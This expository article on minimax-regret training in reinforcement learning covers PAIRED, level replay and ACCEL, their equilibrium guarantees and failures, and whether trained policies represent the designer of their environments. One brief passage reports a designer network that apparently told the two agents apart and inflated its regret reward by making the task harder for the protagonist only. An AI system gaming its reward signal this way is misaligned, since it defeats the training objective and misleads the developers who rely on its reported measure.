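# Does minimax-regret training make a policy reason about the designer of its environments?

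## How minimax-regret training works

Minimax-regret training is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is intended to produce agents that cope with situations their developers did not foresee. While the agent trains, a second process, the designer, keeps supplying new environments and favours those where the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They also gave the name "unsupervised environment design" to the wider problem of generating training environments automatically.

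The developer supplies an environment with blanks in it. In the main example from Dennis and colleagues, the environment is a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. A border of wall leaves 169 free cells, and the blanks are the positions of the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent sees only a five by five patch of cells and the direction it faces, so it has to explore, and its network has a memory for what it has already seen. It receives a reward of $1-0.9\,M/T$ if it reaches the goal at step $M$ of the $T$ steps allowed, and nothing otherwise. The blanks are filled in repeatedly during training, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

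### Levels, regret and equilibrium

A *level*, written $\theta$, is the environment with every blank filled: one maze, with its walls, start and goal in place. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each next action $a$ after a history $h$ of observations; it is the agent's whole way of behaving. The *designer* is whatever process chooses the levels, and one can write it as a probability distribution $\Lambda(\theta)$ over them. (Papers also call it the teacher or the adversary.) The *return* of a policy on a level is its expected score there,

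$$U^{\theta}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. *Regret* is the gap between the best return anyone could have had on that level and the return the policy got:

$$R(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U^{\theta}(\pi')-U^{\theta}(\pi).$$

A student with 60 marks on an exam where 65 was the most anyone could get has a regret of 5, however bad 60 may look. A *minimax-regret policy* is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible,

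$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}R(\pi,\theta).$$

Finally, write $R(\pi,\Lambda)$ for the average regret of a policy over a designer's mix of levels. A policy $\pi^*$ and a designer $\Lambda^*$ are in *equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium, in full) when neither can do better by changing alone:

$$R(\pi^*,\Lambda)\;\le\;R(\pi^*,\Lambda^*)\;\le\;R(\pi,\Lambda^*)\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ and }\Lambda.$$

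### Random, hostile and regret-seeking designers

The simplest designer sets the environment's free parameters at random, a method called domain randomisation. In the maze, randomly placed blocks almost never form long corridors, so the agent learns little more than how to step around obstacles.

A hostile designer's reward is the negative of the agent's return, so its surest strategy is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does and can learn nothing from the level.

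A designer rewarded for the agent's regret gains nothing by walling off the goal, because the agent's return and the best achievable return are then both zero. It has to find solvable mazes that the agent fails to solve, and its reward is higher for easier ones. For example, if the agent fails within a limit of 250 steps, its regret is about 0.93 on a maze with a 20-step solution but 0.28 on one that takes 200 steps (ignoring discounting). The designer therefore starts with the simplest mazes the agent can't solve and has to move on to harder ones as the agent masters them, which produces a curriculum without anyone designing it by hand.

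Dennis and colleagues match these designers to old rules for choosing under ignorance: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason for the random one, Wald's maximin for the hostile one and Savage's minimax regret for the last. Two small payoff examples in their appendix show how the rules come apart. In one, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. By worst-case score A wins, by a single point. By regret B wins easily, since A falls 100 short on one level and B only 1 short on the other. The other example has five levels. A steady policy scores 75 on each, and five gamblers each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The gamblers average 80, so a rule based on averages picks a gambler. The steady policy never has a regret above 25, and every gambler has a regret of 100 somewhere. (This supposes a choice among those six policies.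 A policy that picked one of the gamblers at random would expect 80 on every level, for a regret of 20, which is lower still. Equilibrium arguments generally allow such mixing.)

The same paper gives the general result behind these examples. Suppose outcomes divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the two classes wider than the spread within either, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy does too. The maze reward does not meet the gap condition, because successes range from 0.1 to 1 and failure is 0, so the spread among successes is much wider than the gap. Later papers sometimes describe minimax regret as solving every solvable level, but the result guarantees this only under these conditions.

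### The PAIRED algorithm

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which would take an optimal policy for every maze the designer might build. Nobody has those policies, so Dennis and colleagues use a second agent to estimate that return. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together: the protagonist, which is the policy the developer wants; the antagonist, a second maze-runner whose return is used for the estimate; and the designer, which builds the mazes.

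1. The designer places the agent, then the goal, then the wall blocks one at a time, and so produces a level.
2. The protagonist plays the level several times.
3. The antagonist plays the same level several times.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
5. The designer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts all three networks, and the next round begins.

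If the designer seals off the goal, both agents score zero and the estimated regret is zero, so the designer still has an incentive to build solvable mazes. In one variant, the two maze-runners train on the ordinary maze reward and only the designer trains on regret. This variant produced more complex behaviour in the authors' tests. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward for the maze-runners, because it varies with the other agent's luck and neither maze-runner observes the other.

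### Why the equilibrium policy minimises regret

The central theorem of Dennis and colleagues is that if the three players reach equilibrium, and the designer and antagonist are jointly making their best reply to the protagonist, then the protagonist is a minimax-regret policy.

The proof begins by merging the designer and the antagonist into one player, who chooses a level and a policy whose score on that level sets the protagonist's benchmark. Whatever this player gains, the protagonist loses, so the game is now two-player and zero-sum. Because the merged player can pair each level with the policy that does best there, its best response maximizes the protagonist's true regret, not just the gap to a weaker policy.

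Call the average regret at equilibrium $v$. The merged player cannot gain by switching levels, so no level gives the protagonist a regret above $v$. Now take any other policy. Its average regret on the equilibrium mix of levels is at least $v$, since otherwise the protagonist would have gained by switching to it. A worst case is never milder than an average, so the other policy's worst regret is at least $v$ as well. Hence no policy has a smaller worst-case regret than the protagonist. In symbols, the whole argument is

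$$\max_{\theta}R(\pi^*,\theta)=R(\pi^*,\Lambda^*)\le R(\pi,\Lambda^*)\le\max_{\theta}R(\pi,\theta).$$

Without the condition about a joint best reply, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could always copy the antagonist and bring the estimated regret to zero. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is. If the antagonist never learned to get through long corridors, the protagonist need not learn it either. Dennis and colleagues also tried variants in which whichever agent was scoring best became the antagonist, so the designer no longer had a fixed partner. Those variants did worse on the mazes.

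### Designers that search

The designer can be a random search with a memory instead of a trained network. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use this approach in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* and call it robust prioritized level replay. A generator produces random levels. The agent plays each new level, the program scores the level by estimated regret, and high-scoring levels go into a buffer of limited size. On other rounds, the program draws a level from the buffer, favouring high scores, and the agent trains on it.

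Unusually, the agent never learns from the fresh random levels; it plays them only so that the program can score them. In the equilibrium analysis, if a share $1-p$ of the training levels is random, the equilibrium policy can miss the minimax regret by up to $2(1-p)$ times the range of possible returns, because it is trained partly to do well on unstructured levels. Removing the random levels from training eliminates this gap, so the agent gets a better guarantee from less data. In the paper's maze and car-racing experiments, this also gave better results on unfamiliar levels.

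Random search rarely finds interesting levels in a large design space. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which adds evolution to the search. ACCEL takes a level the agent has just trained on, makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high. In the maze, it starts from empty rooms and builds complicated layouts through many small changes. ACCEL assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that levels similar to a hard level tend to be hard too. Only the regret estimate determines which edited levels are kept. The equilibrium guarantee carries over, so if ACCEL reaches equilibrium, the policy is a minimax-regret policy.

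Neither method has an antagonist, so both instead estimate regret from the agent's value function $V$, which predicts at each step the return still to come. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which a run turned out better than predicted, ignoring the steps where it turned out worse. *Maximum Monte Carlo* averages $R_{\max}-V(s_t)$ over the steps of a run, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the agent has had on the level.

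### What happens short of equilibrium

The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that PAIRED is not guaranteed to reach one and probably does not. The original analysis treats the game as a finite table of policies and levels. Neural networks trained by small adjustments to their weights do not have that structure, so the classical minimax theorem does not apply to them. The inequality above still holds at any true equilibrium, but a network stuck at a mediocre solution is not making its best reply, so the second step of the proof fails.

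Monette and colleagues propose a variant that provably converges. The designer adjusts only the probabilities of a fixed, finite list of levels, is rewarded for spreading probability across them, and learns faster than the agent. Training converges to a point where neither side can improve much by a small change. This is weaker than an equilibrium, because a large change may still lead to a far better policy. In their experiments, they relaxed some of the theorem's conditions because those conditions hurt performance.

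A 2003 theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell, restated in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), gives a more general reason not to take convergence for granted. Suppose each player adjusts by a fixed smooth rule that ignores the other players' payoffs. No such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even when every game considered has exactly one equilibrium. The theorem does not show that minimax-regret training must fail, because it concerns whole neighbourhoods of games, and zero-sum games make up only a small part of any neighbourhood.

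*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies how PAIRED fails. PAIRED's designer must set every detail of a maze before it gets any reward, which makes learning very hard, and it tends to settle on a narrow set of layouts. In the paper's experiments, the mazes grew sparser as training went on. In a car-racing task, the designer found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and the protagonist never recovered. After five million steps, it still failed on simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. This could not happen at an equilibrium, because the protagonist would gain by copying the antagonist, but the learning algorithm did not find that policy. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour, and in some tasks also training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist directly, fixed much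 of the problem.

In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on physics puzzles with prioritized level replay, a search-based designer. In the most complex setting, the method kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and showed little sign of learning from. One known cause of such stagnation is irreducible regret, which no policy can remove because levels that need different actions look the same. Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined another possible cause, that the agent's network was losing its ability to learn. When they limited the growth of the network's weights and changed how it predicted value, performance rose under several designers whose rules they had not changed, which suggests that training falls short of equilibrium partly because of the learner.

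The designer may also be maximising the wrong quantity. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the two value-based estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task and found that they tracked the agent's success rate more than anything resembling regret. As a result, much of the training used levels the agent had already mastered. Training with exact regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it, so the fault was in the estimates. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain why the estimates miss hard levels. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than expected, but on a hard level it usually does worse. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good run, which the agent rarely achieves on a hard level.

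Their replacement compares the most promising point the agent reached with how the run then turned out, so a run that starts well but ends badly scores high. On mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a door, replay with this estimate did far better than replay with either older estimate. However, an over-optimistic value function can give an unsolvable level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This removes unsolvable mazes, but it also removes solvable mazes that the agent always fails, where true regret can be largest.

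Regret estimates that rely on an antagonist can also be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, with a designer that could change the resistance of the joints mid-run. The designer appeared to distinguish the two agents, making the task noticeably harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist, which inflates the estimated regret without exposing any weakness. In the robot experiments that Dennis and colleagues published, the designer receives only the time step and applies the same forces to both agents.

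Some recent systems measure regret differently, and others drop it. In *SPADE*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a single language model writes training environments as program code and also learns to solve them. *SPADE* estimates regret as the difference between the solver's reward with a hint and without one, and the same model writes the hints. *PACE*, by Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), instead scores a level by how far one training update on it moves the policy's parameters. The equilibrium theorem does not cover a designer that scores levels this way. On unfamiliar mazes, agents trained with *PACE* scored 0.964 on average, against 0.808 for the strongest regret-based method.

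Trained policies are therefore at best near the equilibrium, and the theory is exact only at the equilibrium. There the policy is a best reply to a designer that picks the worst levels it can. The proof shows this by comparing returns and assumes nothing about the policy's internals. It leaves open whether a policy that approaches this equilibrium must encode what a worst-case designer would choose and act on it, or can get there just by being good at mazes, whoever built them.

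## What it would mean for a policy to encode its designer

The claim that a policy encodes what its designer would choose can mean at least four things. In order of how much they attribute to the policy, they are:

- *Behavioural match.* The policy does as well against the designer's mix of levels as anyone could who expected that mix.
- *Stored prior.* Something inside the policy stands for how often each kind of level comes up, and the policy uses it as a prior, a probability held before the evidence comes in.
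- *Selection rule.* Something inside the policy stands for the reason those levels come up, namely that the policy does badly on them.
- *Agent model.* The policy represents the designer as an agent that would have chosen other levels had the policy been different.

The division is a reconstruction from work in statistics, economics and machine learning, and the names are not standard. The categories are also not strictly cumulative. For example, a policy could store the right frequencies but act on them badly, and so have a stored prior without a behavioural match.

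A toy environment helps distinguish the four. An agent faces two closed doors and may open one. The designer has hidden a prize behind one of them, worth 3 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. These two levels look the same to the agent, and opening the wrong door gives a regret of 3 on the left level and 1 on the right level. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the general solution of such two-by-two games. Here the minimax-regret policy opens the left door with probability 3/4, for an expected regret of 3/4 on either level. The designer's equilibrium mix puts the prize on the left only a quarter of the time. Against that mix, both doors have an expected regret of 3/4, so the agent gains nothing by changing its policy.

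### Behavioural match

A policy matches the designer's equilibrium mix in behaviour if no other policy has a lower average regret on that mix. Every equilibrium policy meets this condition, because it is half of the definition of equilibrium. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, prove a version for a decision-maker who commits to a rule, sees data $z$ and then acts. If the rule minimises the largest regret, then after almost any data that the least favourable distribution could produce, the prescribed action is the best one for someone who took that distribution as their prior and updated it by Bayes' rule. The same reasoning applies to a maze policy at each history it can reach.

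The condition is very weak. In the two-door example every policy meets it, because both doors are equally good against the designer's mix. Even the policy of always opening the right door meets it, though its worst regret is 3, four times the lowest achievable. A biased coin that sends the agent left three times in four also meets it, and does minimise the largest regret, but the coin keeps no record of where the prizes have been. One can show a behavioural match from the designer's mix and the policy's scores alone, without examining the policy's internals.

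Lim and Park warn against reading beliefs into the result. The least favourable distribution need not be what the decision-maker believes, and there may be more than one such distribution. Which distributions are least favourable also depends on the decision problem. Suppose someone hangs a sign over the doors that points to the prize 80% of the time. The designer's equilibrium mix then moves from 1/4 on the left to 4/7, although the doors and prizes are the same. An ordinary belief about where prizes are would not change just because a better source of information had become available. Lim and Park also give examples in which reasonable researchers would want to abandon a minimax rule after seeing the data, which they would not want to do if they held the beliefs implied by the rule.

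### Stored prior

A policy has a stored prior if it contains a quantity that would have been different had the designer used other frequencies in training, and if it combines that quantity with evidence to choose actions. The coin has no stored prior. An outsider who knew the prizes could work out the designer's mix from the coin's bias, but the sign has no effect on how the coin lands.

A program with a stored prior could play the version with the sign by storing 4/7 as the chance that the prize is on the left. When the sign points left, Bayes' rule raises this chance to about 84%, and the program opens the left door. When the sign points right, the chance drops to 1/4, which makes the doors equally good, and the program opens the left one two times in seven. This tie-break brings the regret down to 3/7 on both levels, but it has to come from somewhere other than the stored number. The program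 has no selection rule, since it would store the same number if a machine with a fixed bias had placed the prizes.

Evidence for a stored prior would come from finding the number that encodes it, overwriting that number, and seeing whether the policy's actions shift as Bayes' rule predicts. Bayesian accounts of trained memory, discussed later, bear on whether real networks work like this. Being able to describe a policy's states as beliefs is much weaker evidence. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) develops a way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden environment, without considering how anyone built the machine. The environment in such an interpretation need not be the real one. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal states influence hidden events.

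### Selection rule

Dennis and colleagues define a designer as a function from policies to distributions over levels,

$$\Lambda:\Pi\to\Delta(\Theta^{T}),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and the $T$ allows the environment's settings to change at every time step. A stored prior corresponds to one output of this function, the mix that the designer produces for the policy as it stands. A policy with a selection rule represents some of the function itself, and so has an estimate of which levels would come up if its weaknesses were different.

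A program could count how often it opens each door, work out which level gives it more regret, and raise its estimate that the prize is where that level puts it. To test for this, one could jam the left door for a while, forcing the program to use the right one, without revealing where any prize is. Its estimate that the prize is behind the left door should then rise if it has a selection rule, and stay the same if it has only a stored prior.

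Savage proves that a minimax policy has the same regret on every level that appears in some equilibrium mix. At the closed doors that regret is 3/4 on both sides, so the rule of choosing levels where the policy does worst favours neither door. The designer's split of 1/4 to 3/4 comes instead from the requirement that the agent gain nothing by switching doors. A policy could therefore represent the selection rule perfectly and still not represent the designer's frequencies, unless it also solved the game.

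### Agent model

The last claim requires a criterion for being an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that something is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would keep switching the heater the same way after someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

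"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse goes left instead. The mouse also adapts to the ice, but it would stop doing so if its position didn't affect whether it got cheese, which shows that it adapts to the ice in order to get cheese.

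In the two-door game, the designer places the prize, and the policy determines how much regret results. Replacing the policy is therefore one way to change what the designer's actions lead to. If the agent always opened the same door, the designer would put every prize behind the other one. But replacing the policy is not enough to distinguish an agent model from a selection rule, because a fixed link between failures and levels also predicts different levels for a different policy. To distinguish them, one has to change what the designer gains.

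Suppose that, starting tomorrow, the designer is rewarded when the agent succeeds. The door-counting program will still estimate that the prize is where the program does worst, as if the designer were a mechanism that responds to regret. A policy that models the designer as an agent, once told of the change, would expect the prize behind the left door, which the policy usually opens. If the designer instead received a fixed sum whatever happened, that model would give no reason to expect the prize's location to depend on the agent's habits.

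The maze-running networks from the previous section cannot receive such information because they observe only a small patch of cells and a direction. Any evidence that one of them had an agent model would have to be indirect.

Whether the designer is an agent is separate from whether the policy represents it as one. Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces, because that policy would behave differently only after retraining. By the same reasoning, a designer network counts as an agent while it trains, since it is adapting to the policy, but generally not once it is frozen. A policy might wrongly represent a frozen designer as an agent, or not represent an adapting designer at all.

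### Broad competence and explicit anticipation

*Broad competence* is robustness that comes from acting well on each level once the agent has observed its features, whoever chose the level. If the doors are made of glass, the agent can see the prize, and the policy of opening the door in front of it has no regret on either level. This policy therefore has a behavioural match with every possible designer's mix, and it needs none of the other three properties.

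*Explicit anticipation* is robustness that comes from an internal representation of what the designer would choose, which the policy uses to pick its actions. At minimum, the representation is a stored prior; a selection rule or an agent model would be a richer form. A network that held a record of the designer's frequencies would not count if the record never affected its actions.

A single policy may show competence in some situations and anticipation in others. Suppose some levels have glass doors and others have closed doors with a sign. A policy could go straight to any prize it sees, and fall back on the stored 4/7 when it sees none. Deleting that number would spoil its play only at the closed doors.

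The coin-flipping policy has neither competence nor anticipation, because it cannot observe the feature that matters and represents nothing about the designer. It is robust only because it randomises in the right proportion. Robustness can therefore also come from hedging that training has built into the policy's behaviour.

### As-if adversaries

Entropy regularisation, a common training method, is a well-understood case of such hedging. It adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to an agent's reward, and developers mostly use it to keep the agent exploring. Nobody tampers with the reward during training, and there need not be a designer.

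Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that a policy that is optimal for a regularized objective is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary that is penalized for departing from the original reward. With an entropy bonus, the penalty grows exponentially for large changes. Their theorem covers any objective that is concave in how often the policy visits each state and action and that satisfies a continuity condition. This includes some forms of imitation learning, so even an agent that has no reward function and only copies an expert can be described mathematically as playing against an adversary.

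Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes of reward the adversary may make and which is the worst. The argument is short when there is only one decision. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, here an equal chance of each action. The second term is a penalty for departing from it, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. (With this $\pi_0$, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant.) The step that brings in an adversary is an identity for the penalty:

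$$\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\max_{\Delta r}\sum_a\pi(a)\,\Delta r(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(a)}\le1.$$

The right-hand side is the most reward that an adversary could take from the agent by cutting the reward of each action by $\Delta r(a)$, if it can cut the reward of one action only by raising that of another. Subtracting the penalty therefore subtracts this maximum loss, so an agent that maximises penalised reward also maximises its worst-case reward. The adversary's best choice is $\Delta r(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which cuts the reward of actions that are more likely under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$.

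Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. For $\beta=1$ the numbers come out as follows.

| Action | Reward | Chance under the optimal policy | Adversary's cut | Reward after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.100 | 0.574 | 0.139 | 0.961 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.426 | −0.161 | 0.961 |

After the worst change both actions are worth 0.961, so the agent is indifferent between them, as players who randomise at an equilibrium always are. This policy averages at least 0.961 against any change within the adversary's budget. An agent that always took action A could get as little as 0.407, because the adversary could then raise the value of B freely, without any disadvantage to itself, and use the whole budget on A.

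This match with a worst-case adversary is provable, but the adversary took no part in training. The policy also doesn't determine which adversary it is matched with. If we interpret the same chances, 0.574 and 0.426, as the result of a penalty with $\beta=10$, every change the adversary makes is a tenth as large. Brekelmans and colleagues show that any random policy has such an adversarial interpretation once the form and strength of the penalty are fixed, though indifference holds only if the policy is optimal. It would be odd to say that the policy encodes one of these adversaries in particular.

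Finding the designer's choices inside a policy is not enough to show explicit anticipation, because the policy also has to use them as information about the designer. Brekelmans and colleagues also prove that, for the optimal policy, the adversary's cut to each action the policy uses equals the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state. Many learning algorithms calculate advantages anyway. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent on a small grid earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water, and it learns from a table of values for each state and action. An investigator could work out the adversary's whole strategy from that table, even though the table records only how good each action is.

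The regularisation results mean that a behavioural match does not establish any of the stronger claims. They do not show that a policy trained against a real designer lacks a stored prior or a selection rule, because a real designer's choices, unlike an as-if adversary's, affect what the policy experiences.

### Nature as an opponent, and Rawls's enemy

Statisticians had a version of this dispute long before machine learning. In Abraham Wald's theory of 1950, a statistician picks a procedure as if in a zero-sum game against Nature, which picks the true state of the world. Descriptions differ in what they attribute to the statistician. The *Statistical game* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives only the formal roles, with Nature as the first player and the statistician's loss as Nature's payoff. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) has the statistician assume that Nature wants to maximise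 the risk, and *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) likens the procedure to a game with a "malevolent Nature". John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied the rules for playing such games by the axioms they satisfy.

Savage, who put the rule in terms of regret (which he preferred to call loss), rejected the malevolent reading. He blamed it on people who equated the minimax rule with game theory because the mathematics is nearly identical. He calls nature's mixed strategies, which correspond to the designer's mix here, a useful mathematical device with little if any relevance to interpreting the rule. Wald had suggested treating them as an unknown, or fictitious, prior, but Savage found that this does not carry over neatly to regret. If the prior were a real fact, the natural benchmark would be the best that someone who knew the prior could do, which is usually lower than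 the best that someone who knew the true state could do. The worst case is the same with either benchmark, but he still saw no convincing interpretation of the mixtures.

He also thought critics called the rule pessimistic because they confused regret with low income. Suppose a ladder may be defective. Replacing it costs 1, using it brings 1 if it is sound, and falling off costs 10. A person who guards against the lowest income buys a new ladder no matter how many tests the old one passes, because the tests cannot rule out a fall. Under the regret rule, throwing away a sound ladder counts as a shortfall of 2, so a good enough test changes the decision. Someone who believed in a hostile Nature would have less reason to care about the test.

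The philosopher John Rawls made the same distinction in political theory. His parties choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) remarks that his two principles are those a person would choose for a society in which "his enemy is to assign him his place," an image he had already used in his 1958 essay "Justice as Fairness." He adds that the parties do not assume that a "malevolent opponent" decides their place, since they should not reason from false premises. He bases their caution on their situation: they cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little for gains above a secure minimum, and some of the other outcomes would be intolerable.

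Rawls says in a footnote that his example of the maximin rule is not a game of strategy, because the circumstances do not depend on what the person decides. During minimax-regret training, the levels do depend on the policy. A policy that represented a designer looking for its weaknesses would therefore represent its training accurately, but usually not the mazes it is given afterwards.

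## When one policy is best on every level

The case for competence alone is strongest when a single policy can do as well as possible on every level. This is true of the glass doors in the previous section and of a maze that the agent sees in full. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) mainly uses policies of this kind, which take the level as an input. Such a policy can follow the best route through each maze, so doing well on one level never makes it do worse on another.

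### The zero-regret argument

Suppose some policy $\pi_0$ has $R(\pi_0,\theta)=0$ on every level $\theta$. Then:

1. *It is a minimax-regret policy.* Regret is never negative, so no policy can have a largest regret below zero. Any other minimax-regret policy must have zero regret on every level too.
2. *It is a best response to every designer.* Its average regret is zero on any mix of levels, and no policy can have less.
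3. *The designer is indifferent among all levels.* Every level gives the designer a reward of zero, and so does every mix.
4. *It is in equilibrium with every designer.* Neither side can gain by changing alone, whatever mix $\Lambda$ the designer uses.

When the doors were closed, the designer's equilibrium mix put the prize on the left exactly a quarter of the time, but with glass doors any split is an equilibrium, including always left and always right. So there is no single worst-case choice of levels for the policy to encode. The rule of choosing the levels with the most regret still applies, but for $\pi_0$ it selects every level. A policy could represent that rule, but this would not help it, because the best action at a glass door is the same whichever levels the rule selects.

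Real training stops short of zero regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for this. When the policy sees the level and its largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels. This is because the minimum is zero, so the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on each level and therefore on average. The designer may now get more regret from one level than from another, but the difference is at most $\varepsilon$. Which level gives the most regret depends on where the policy still makes mistakes, so two equally good policies can have different worst levels.

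### Success wherever success is possible

Zero regret means matching the best return exactly. The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues, stated in the first section, has a weaker requirement, that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. It also requires a gap between the returns for success and failure. If successes are worth between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, and failures between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, the gap $C=S_{\min}-F_{\max}$ must be larger than the spread within either class. On a solvable level, the policy that the theorem assumes and the best policy both succeed, so the assumed policy's regret is at most the spread among successes. On an unsolvable level, every policy fails, so its regret is at most the spread among failures. Its largest regret is therefore below $C$. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least $C$ there, so it can't be a minimax-regret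 policy.

The proof treats every outcome as a definite success or failure, which matters once policies can randomise. In the first section's example of a steady policy and five gamblers, successes are worth 75 or 100 and failures 0, so the conditions hold. But picking a gambler at random fails one time in five, even though it has a lower worst-case regret than the steady policy.

With randomisation, the same reasoning only limits the chance of failure. If the levels involve no chance, a policy that fails on a solvable level with probability $q$ has an expected regret of at least $qC$ on that level. So for a minimax-regret policy, $q$ is at most the larger of the two spreads divided by $C$, which is one third in the example. This limit is zero if all successes are worth the same and all failures are worth the same. In that case, a policy that always succeeds where it can has zero regret, and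 the previous argument applies in full.

Neither the conditions nor the proof refer to a designer. The theorem holds equally for a minimax-regret policy that someone wrote by hand.

### What agents learned in the mazes

Dennis and colleagues tested whether PAIRED produces this kind of competence on layouts the agents had not trained on. They trained each method from five random starting points and ran each agent ten times on each test layout. PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials on the Labyrinth layout and 18% on the Maze layout. Agents trained on random levels never reached it on either. Agents trained with a hostile designer reached it in 10% of Labyrinth trials and no Maze trials.

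These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and the comparison with random levels was unfair. Jiang and colleagues report that the random mazes had 25 wall blocks, while PAIRED's designer could place 50. When they gave both methods 50, the agents trained on random levels did better than PAIRED's. Random mazes with that many blocks contain enough structure that agents trained on them solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps.

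*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports a later comparison on the same two layouts, with five training runs per method and 100 trials per run.

| Source of training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED's designer | 45% | 2% |
| Random, 0 to 60 blocks | 45% | 43% |
| Random search with replay | 55% | 54% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 97% | 52% |
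| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 86% | 72% |

Runs of the same method varied a lot, with standard errors on Maze of around 20 percentage points for every method except PAIRED, so the order of the last four rows there is uncertain. Trained designers have continued to do poorly. In experiments by Mead and colleagues, a designer network that built the whole maze in advance did much worse than all the other methods. A designer network that generated each part of the maze only as it came into the agent's view did about as well as replay, but training took roughly four times as long.

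The agents' behaviour is more informative than their scores. Jiang and colleagues observed that their agent solved mazes by an approximate right-hand rule, following the wall on its right. The ACCEL agents approximately followed the left-hand rule. The ACCEL researchers also tested agents trained only on 15-by-15 mazes on mazes of 51 by 51 cells. The ACCEL agents solved 53% of these, agents trained by random search with replay solved 25%, and agents trained by the other methods failed.

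Wall-following uses only what is near the agent, and it works in any maze whose walls are all connected, whoever built it. A broadly competent policy would be expected to behave this way. But this is evidence only about behaviour, and a network that follows walls might also store a record of its training levels.

### Interchangeable designers

Jiang and colleagues proved that random search with replay has the same equilibrium guarantee as PAIRED. This supports a further argument for competence, though the argument is a reconstruction, since they do not discuss what the policy represents. PAIRED's designer is a network that learns to exploit the policy, whereas the replay method only keeps a scored list of random levels. If the guarantee required the policy to represent a purposeful designer, it should fail for the replay method, which has none. The guarantee still holds for that method, so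 it cannot require the policy to represent such a designer.

The designer's nature is irrelevant to the guarantee because the proof compares average regrets on the equilibrium mix $\Lambda^*$, and the designer enters only as that probability distribution. The proof applies equally to a trained network, a list of saved levels or a process of random mutation, provided that it produces this mix. Jiang and colleagues assume that the replay rule finds the levels with the most regret, but a real list holds only levels that the random generator happened to produce.

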